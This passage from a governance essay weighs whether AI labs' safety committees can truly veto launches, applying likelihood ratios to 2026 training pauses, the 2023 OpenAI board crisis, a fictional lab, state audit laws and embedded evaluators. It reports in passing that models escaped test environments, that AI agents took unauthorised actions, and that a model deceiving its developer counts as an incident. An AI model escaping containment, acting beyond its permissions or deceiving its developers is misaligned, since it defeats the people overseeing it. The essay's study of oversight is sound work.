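The share price may matter more in judging the next pause than this one. Executives now know that investors can reward a pause, so a leadership that cares mainly about its share price has a new reason to announce one. That raises $a$ for every later stop, so an identical pause in 2027 would be weaker evidence than Anthropic's was.

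The executives' sincerity makes little difference when judging a veto. Jackson thinks many people in the industry really do fear what they are building, and that seems right. But a chief executive who pauses, whether out of fear or for applause, has chosen to pause, and nobody had to stop them. Sincerity matters a great deal when predicting how the company will treat its next dangerous model, but an assessor should keep that judgement separate from the one about the veto.

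### Pressure from outside

The stops may also have been a response to an open letter. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some in the industry saw recent training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result.

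The letter is an odd example of outside pressure because people supposedly under pressure signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Jared Kaplan also signed. If he was still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he and Amodei, the chief executive he might have to resist, had publicly asked for the same thing. That makes a conflict between them over a pause unlikely, and Kaplan's authority is still untested.

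The labs also faced less friendly pressure. OpenAI's cancellation became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe lab. Voters' anger about AI had helped shape the November midterm elections, and the delay to pretraining lasts until about the time the new Congress sits.

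The timing of the stops is weak evidence that pressure caused them, because pressure was so constant in the autumn of 2026 that any stop would have followed some of it. Comparing companies would be more informative. According to Johnson, models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments during the summer, and employees of both signed the letter. If an assessor found that neither company had held anything back, pressure alone could not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did.

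Pressure can also strengthen a safety function for a while. A head of safety who can say "a senator will ask us about this" is more likely to win an argument, so pressure may raise $c$ as well as $a$. But she loses that authority when the senators move on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. A stop from a quiet year, with no letter and no hearings, would be a better test of the safety function than any of these stops.

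### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

None of the publicised stops of 2026 shows a safety function in open conflict with a chief executive. OpenAI's board did oppose its chief executive in November 2023 but lost.

On 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

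The directors had the strongest kind of formal authority and used it, but they could not sustain their decision because it depended on people who were free to quit. An assessor who had read only the charter in October 2023 would have concluded that the board could overrule the chief executive whenever it liked.

The case is an imperfect guide to a safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Removing a popular chief executive is also far more drastic than delaying a model, and the 700 people who threatened to resign would probably not have done so over a two-week delay. The directors gave staff almost no reasons, whereas a committee that refused a model like GPT-6.1 Astra could cite the model's test results.

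Employees' threats to resign might also strengthen a safety veto. In 2023 the employees threatened to leave in support of the chief executive. In 2026 many employees of the leading labs were asking for a slower pace, so a chief executive who launched a model over his safety team's objection might face resignations himself. Nobody has tested this, and employees who hold shares in a company that is about to go public might be reluctant to delay a launch.

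Still, a board needs some final remedy against a chief executive who ignores a delay, and the obvious one is to replace him. OpenAI's directors tried to replace theirs in 2023 and failed. The directors have changed since, and two state attorneys general now have agreements with the company, so the failure is weaker evidence against the board's authority now than it was then. If 4% of labs whose board has real authority today, and 6% of labs whose board has none, had lost such a fight three years earlier, the likelihood ratio would be 0.67. An assessor who had put the probability that OpenAI's board has real authority at 50% would then lower it to 40%.

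### How far each stop should move an assessor

The table applies the formula to the stops of 2026, with $c$ at 50% throughout.

| Stop | What is known about leadership's wishes | Chance that leadership would have stopped anyway | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Its models had just broken into another company | 90% | 1.06 |
| OpenAI's hold on large runs until 28 August | It kept the hold after the emergency had passed | 80% | 1.13 |
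| Delayed release of Astra | It announced the delay and cited its own framework | 80% | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's September training pause | It had just disclosed unauthorised actions by AI agents | 90% | 1.06 |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It had planned an October launch; its view after the tests is unknown | 50% | 1.5 |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | The chief executive publicised the danger | 80% | 1.13 |
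| Anthropic's launches paused for better classifiers | Unknown | 70% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | The chief executive had campaigned for a slowdown | 90% | 1.06 |

An assessor shouldn't multiply OpenAI's five ratios together, because the same executives made or accepted all five decisions within about three months. If they were cautious in August, they were probably cautious in September.

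A single document could greatly change the ratio in the most promising row. If a dated message showed an executive pushing for the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after reading Jain's test results, the chance that leadership would have stopped the launch anyway might fall to 10%. The ratio would then rise to 5.5, and an assessor who began at even odds would put the probability of a real veto at about 85%. If a message instead showed that Altman had cancelled the launch before anybody objected, the ratio would be close to 1.

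## Combining the evidence, from outside and with closer access

Taken alone, the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra moves an assessor from even odds to 60%. The assessor must also combine this with evidence from policies, organisation charts and past launches to reach one probability. The hard part of multiplying the likelihood ratios is to avoid counting the same fact twice and to remember how rough the ratios are. One record from inside the company can outweigh everything the assessor learned from public sources.

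### A fictional lab seen from outside

Marlow is a fictional AI lab whose safety committee has never publicly refused a launch. But Marlow keeps the committee's proceedings secret and has released few models that posed new dangers, so the lack of a public refusal has a ratio close to 1. The assessor can leave it out. The table lists five other findings from public documents and news reports. All the ratios are illustrative.

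| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 | 50% |
| Marlow's policy requires the committee's approval for every launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The same policy lets the chief executive override the committee | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The head of safety reports to the head of research | 1/1.3 | 0.58 | 37% |
| Two launches came out late and without features Marlow had advertised, and the company credited its safety review | 2 | 1.15 | 54% |
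| Marlow's executives cancelled a release on safety grounds | 1.3 | 1.5 | 60% |

Each finding multiplies the odds:

$$1 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1.3} \times 2 \times 1.3 = 1.5.$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, so after reading a policy, an organisation chart and a year of news, the assessor is only slightly more confident than at the start. The order of the findings does not affect the result. The override clause lowers the odds by more than the approval clause raises them, because it states in writing who wins a dispute. Only the changed launches bring the estimate back above 50%.

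### Findings that share a source

Multiplying is valid only if each ratio allows for the findings already counted. If $A$ is the changed launches and $B$ is the cancelled release, the correct ratio for $B$ is

$$\frac{P(B \mid A, \text{real})}{P(B \mid A, \text{empty})}.$$

Both findings about Marlow rest on the company's own statements. A lab that likes to advertise its caution will announce its delays and cancellations whether or not anyone had the power to impose them.

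Suppose that 60% of labs with a real veto and 30% of labs with an empty one publicise changed launches, which gives the ratio of 2. Suppose also that 34% of labs that publicise changes announce a cancellation, compared with 14% of labs that don't, and that whether the veto is real makes no further difference. Then 26% of labs with a real veto and 20% of labs with an empty one announce a cancellation, so a cancellation on its own has a ratio of 1.3. But the assessor already knows that Marlow publicises its changes, and such a lab has a 34% chance of announcing a cancellation whether its veto is real or empty, so the correct ratio is 1. Dropping the cancellation leaves odds of 1.15 to 1, or 54%.

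Findings that count against a lab can overlap too. A chief executive who writes himself an override may also tend to have safety report to research. If the reporting line adds no evidence beyond the override clause, the assessor should drop it as well, which returns the estimate to 60%. An assessor who checks for overlap only among the favourable findings will be too pessimistic.

It helps to group the findings by origin and give each group a single ratio. Marlow's approval and override clauses come from the same policy, and together they let the chief executive overrule the committee only if he does so openly. The assessor might give that arrangement a ratio of 0.75, as in the table, or 0.9 if the policy also requires the chief executive to publish his reasons.

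### One conflict case from the internal records

Suppose Marlow opens its records. In March the head of safety objected to the launch of a new model, and the chief executive wrote to the board that he wanted to launch on schedule anyway. The committee refused. He didn't use his override, and the model waited seven weeks for better safeguards. If this case has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds that the veto is real rise from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 90%.

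In another version, the chief executive receives the same objection but launches the next morning without giving reasons. With a ratio of 1/6, the odds fall to 0.25 and the probability to 20%.

A ratio of 6 would be right if labs with a real veto upheld the objection in 60% of conflict cases and overruled it without reasons in 10%, while labs with an empty veto did the reverse. The other 30% of cases at both kinds of lab would end in a compromise or a reasoned override and have a ratio of 1. A strong safety head sometimes loses, and a weak one can win when the chief executive doesn't care much about the launch, so the ratio isn't higher.

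On these figures, an assessor whose estimate is 60% before reading a conflict case has a 40% chance of raising it to 90%, a 30% chance of lowering it to 20%, and a 30% chance of leaving it at 60%. No single finding in Marlow's public record moved the estimate as far as either of those changes would.

A conflict case carries so much weight because the structural signs only help predict how a conflict would end. A reporting line to the head of research makes an objection more likely to stall on the way up, but it might still get through. Leadership can also arrange most structural signs in advance with little effort, whereas giving way in a real dispute means missing the launch date. It would take seven independent signs with a ratio of 1.3 to match one conflict case with a ratio of 6, and few labs could supply seven signs that don't overlap.

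How much weight a case deserves depends on who picked it. Suppose Marlow had five conflict cases and showed the assessor only the best one. With the percentages above, and treating the cases as independent, a lab with a real veto could show at least one upheld objection 99% of the time, and a lab with an empty veto could do so 41% of the time. The ratio falls from 6 to 2.4, and the final probability from 90% to 78%. The assessor should therefore see all the cases or choose one at random. It also matters which cases the safety function lost. If it won three disputes about minor products but lost both about the flagship model, its veto is probably empty where the danger is greatest.

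### How wrong the ratios could be

Nobody has measured any of these ratios, because nobody has a list of AI labs whose vetoes are known to be real or empty. If all five of the ratios from Marlow's public record were 1.5 times too high, the correct odds would be 0.2 and the probability 17%. If all five were 1.5 times too low, the probability would be 92%.

Errors of that size would usually cancel in part. If they are independent, the product of the ratios is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5, which puts the outside estimate between 38% and 79%. The ratio of 2 for changed launches is generous, since product teams often alter launches that nobody much wanted to defend. Lowering that ratio alone to 1.2 reduces the estimate to 47%.

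The next table shows how the conflict case changes each outside estimate, with the original ratio of 6 and a more cautious 3.

| Estimate from outside | Upheld, ratio 3 | Upheld, ratio 6 | Overruled, ratio 1/3 | Overruled, ratio 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 64% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| 60% | 82% | 90% | 33% | 20% |
| 79% | 92% | 96% | 55% | 38% |

An upheld objection makes the veto more likely real than empty in every row, and an overruled objection makes it more likely empty in all but one combination. The direction of the judgement is therefore fairly robust once there is a conflict case, though the exact percentage is not. Without such a case, reasonable people can disagree about whether Marlow's veto is more likely real or empty.

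The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks only a quarter of labs have a real veto should put the chance that Marlow's is real at 33% after seeing its public record, and at 75% after the upheld objection.

### What attorneys general and regulators can see

OpenAI's restructuring agreements give the attorneys general of California and Delaware a direct interest in whether Zico Kolter's committee can delay a model's release. They also supervise charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so they can ask for minutes and emails that no journalist could get. The reported terms don't give the public access to those records.

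Regulators under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act get less information than their role suggests. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that these laws generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

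A conflict case may not count as an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines critical safety incidents by events such as deaths, injuries, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The Act's definitions closely track those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a chief executive overrules the head of safety and no such event follows, the company has no incident to report. Regulators would probably hear of the dispute only from a whistleblower.

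### Auditors under the Illinois law

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, but audits don't start until 2028.

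The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out its safety framework.

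This clause comes closest in these laws to requiring auditors to check whether a veto is real. Its value depends on how auditors read "empowerment". One auditor might only name the safety officer and describe her reporting line, which would add little to what Marlow's outside assessor already knew. Another might ask for every objection from the past year and compare them with what the company launched. The statute permits the second reading but doesn't require it.

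The rest of the audit checks whether the company complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. If Marlow's framework requires the committee's approval for each launch, the auditor can check whether the committee gave it. Otherwise, the company can't breach the framework by ignoring the committee. If OpenAI keeps its decision rights outside the document it designates in Illinois, as it does in California, an auditor could find full compliance without examining who won any dispute.

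Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Avoiding embarrassment is not a listed reason, so it would not justify redacting an overruled objection. The Illinois attorney general also receives the redacted copy, and access on request is subject to the same redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads about the conflict case in full.

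There may also be too few people able to do the work. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed the existing standards for financial statements, and those don't explain how to tell whether a head of safety could have stopped a launch.

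### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has already given outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak directly to staff, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Marlow's assessor needed this access to find the conflict case.

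In October a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, began working under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. The company can, however, require redactions.

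METR's earlier terms included an unused veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. They changed only minor wording and some methodology in response to its comments, and they state that they didn't change any conclusion during that process. Readers can't tell from this whether they wrote more gently from the start because they knew about the veto.

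Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in November, after giving METR much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material.

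Even so, the private documents changed what outsiders could learn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it called an overall speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Labs normally decide for themselves whether a threshold has been crossed, so an informed second opinion is valuable to anyone judging a veto.

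These reviews concern the models' risks and the pace of research. An evaluator with the same access could also list Anthropic's conflict cases and find out what happens when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, which the company's policy doesn't settle. Neither task would require much of the technical detail that Anthropic redacted.

Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and no meaningful independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

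METR can't stop a launch, as he says, but an evaluator can supply evidence about a veto without holding one. If Anthropic ended METR's access soon after a critical report, outsiders would notice and could draw their own conclusions. The objection about independence is harder to answer, because friendly evaluators may not ask about the disputes that would embarrass their friends.

### What legislators and companies have proposed

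Outside evaluators would have more influence if their findings could lead to a forced stop. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted companies to be required to fix what the testers find, and responsibilities to be clearly assigned, so that evaluation doesn't become a "checkbox exercise".

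Anthropic proposed such a tool in a letter to the governor of California on 15 October, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would alert the state's attorney general to dangerous models. If the attorney general thought a catastrophe might be close, they could ask a court to halt a model's release, internal use or further development. In its own recommendations to the governor, OpenAI backed in-house auditors and shutdown controls, but not court orders.

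Court orders would affect the veto itself as well as the evidence about it. A chief executive who overrules a serious objection today has little to fear from outsiders if they never hear of it. If an evaluator could take the same objection to the attorney general, the chief executive might prefer to accept a delay from his own committee, which could give real authority to a veto that previously had none.

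The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators. Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes embedded evaluators and audits. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

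| Who has or could have access | Status in December 2026 | What they may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, at OpenAI | Agreements in force | Records they ask for | Whatever they choose to release |
| Regulators in California | Law in force | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers' reports | Mainly what companies publish |
| Regulators in New York | Law takes effect in January 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports | Mainly what companies publish |
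| Auditors in Illinois | Law passed; audits start in 2028 | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report |
| METR, at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | Much of what an employee sees | METR's conclusions, after redactions |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Voluntary, announced in September | Much of what an employee sees | No settled rules |
| Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's Californian plan | Proposed | Access from inside the lab | Depends on the final text |

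### Publishing veto counts

Each year, a regulator could ask each lab how many conflict cases it had and how many each ended with the objection upheld, overruled, or settled by compromise. An auditor would check the counts against the escalation log. Labs could report these counts without revealing anything about how their models work. Outsiders would learn more from even a count of zero than from public silence, which may hide vetoes.

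Illinois could probably include veto counts, if it had them, in a report that its law already requires. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report each year on critical safety incidents in anonymised, aggregated form, and it may add other information that it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The law doesn't oblige companies to supply veto counts.

Pooled totals would give the labs some protection, but assessors would learn little about any one lab from them. Suppose four labs have five conflict cases each, and the agency reports that safety staff won 10 of the 20. Every lab might have upheld about half of its safety staff's objections, or two labs might have upheld all of them and the other two none. Assessors could still use the total to set ratios, for which they now have to invent figures such as the 60% and 10% behind Marlow's conflict case.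 The labs' anonymity would also be weak, because there are so few large developers that journalists could often match a reported stop with a delayed launch.

Counts for each lab, published after a delay, would be more informative. The right delay depends on what the lab is protecting. Labs replace their best models within months, so the technical details of a dispute quickly lose much of their commercial value. A description of how to build a weapon, however, stays dangerous. But safety leaders change quickly, and a count published two years late might cover only people who have since left. Six months seems reasonable for the bare numbers, and accounts of individual cases should wait longer.

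### Rehearsing a stop

A lab with no conflict cases could still rehearse one. In an operational drill, the head of safety orders a real training run to pause without warning the engineers. An observer records how long the run takes to stop, whether the engineers obey her or call the head of research first, and whether anyone knows how to restart the run safely. The drill can uncover simple failures, such as a safety head who has written authority to stop a run but lacks the computer permissions to do it.

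Passing the drill is weak evidence that the veto would hold in a conflict, because the chief executive knows that the pause will last only an hour. Suppose 90% of labs with a real veto and 70% of labs with an empty one would pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and would raise Marlow's outside estimate from 60% to 66%. A failure has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, and would lower it to 33%. The drill is therefore better at exposing a veto that doesn't work than at confirming one that does. Anthropic made a related point in its letter to Governor Newsom. It agreed that labs should be able to shut their models down quickly in an emergency, but warned that a law focused only on this could give false comfort.

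An auditor can run a discussion exercise with the directors, the chief executive and the head of safety, using a fictional scenario in which alarming test results arrive three days before a launch. Each of them writes down privately who would make the decision and what would happen if the head of safety refused. If the chief executive writes that he would decide and the head of safety writes that the committee would, the lab has found an ambiguity in its rules before a real launch decision depended on them. The chief executive's promise to respect a refusal would be weak evidence of a real veto, since he gives up nothing by making it, but an admission that he would launch anyway would be strong evidence that the veto has no real authority.

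The most informative rehearsal would be one that leadership believed was real. The board could agree in advance that once a year the head of safety will object to a launch and maintain the objection for 48 hours, at a time known only to her and the auditor. The chief executive would then respond as he would to any other objection. The exercise might also improve how he handles genuine objections, because he couldn't be sure which ones were tests and would have a reason to treat them all properly.

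But a staged objection has to include test results that researchers might recognise as fake, and it could delay a valuable launch. It could also teach executives to suspect that any alarming result is a drill, which would be dangerous in a real emergency. Most labs would do better to start with the open exercises and keep the deceptive one for a minor product, if they use it at all.

### What closer access could damage

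Labs have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. An account of why a committee stopped a model may reveal a dangerous ability or a training method that rivals could copy. But judging the veto mostly requires knowing who objected, what the chief executive wanted and who prevailed, and a lab can usually disclose that with the technical content removed. An outside reader can also check whether the lab removed too much. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, examined all five redactions and judged that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

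Closer access can also stop people from talking frankly. If a model later hurts someone, a written objection that the chief executive overruled would strongly help the victim's lawyers. The company's lawyers know this and may tell staff to raise concerns by phone. Executives may stop writing down that they want to launch, which would remove the kind of record that made Marlow's case so informative. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers in the state's hands from freedom of information requests, but a court can still order a company to produce its own emails. Letting an auditor read everything while the public sees only counts would reduce the problem but not remove it. The loss of frankness is probably the most serious drawback of closer access, because frank early conversations prevent dangerous launches more often than formal refusals do.

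Auditors may become too close to the company they audit. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or government. The Illinois law lets a company pay its auditor but forbids either to have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether being a large customer would count.

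The pool of experts is also small. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to offend it.

The possibility that an auditor is captured weakens favorable reports much more than unfavorable ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Marlow's auditor is captured, and that a captured auditor always reports an upheld objection. Labs with a real veto would then receive such a report 72% of the time and labs with an empty one 37%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.9 and the final probability from 90% to 74%. A report that the chief executive overruled an objection without giving reasons keeps its ratio of 1/6, because only an honest auditor would make it. By the same reasoning,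 METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that the company hasn't captured METR.

Publishing evidence along with the verdict makes capture easier to detect. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists can tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones only if the evaluators explain their evidence and methods. Readers could better judge a veto's authority for themselves if an auditor wrote "We read all seven conflict cases, and the safety function won four" instead of just "we found the safety function suitably empowered", especially if the auditor also described what each launch was worth to the company.

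Finally, once veto counts are public, a lab has a reason to stage vetoes. A chief executive could send an email demanding a launch he didn't care about, let the committee refuse it, and show the auditor the refusal as evidence of a real conflict. If this raised the share of labs with an empty veto that can show an upheld objection from 10% to 40%, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and Marlow's case would support a probability of only 69%. An auditor can make staging harder by checking whether the company had signed up customers, booked computing power and briefed investors before the objection, since few executives would spend that much on a launch they wanted the committee to block.
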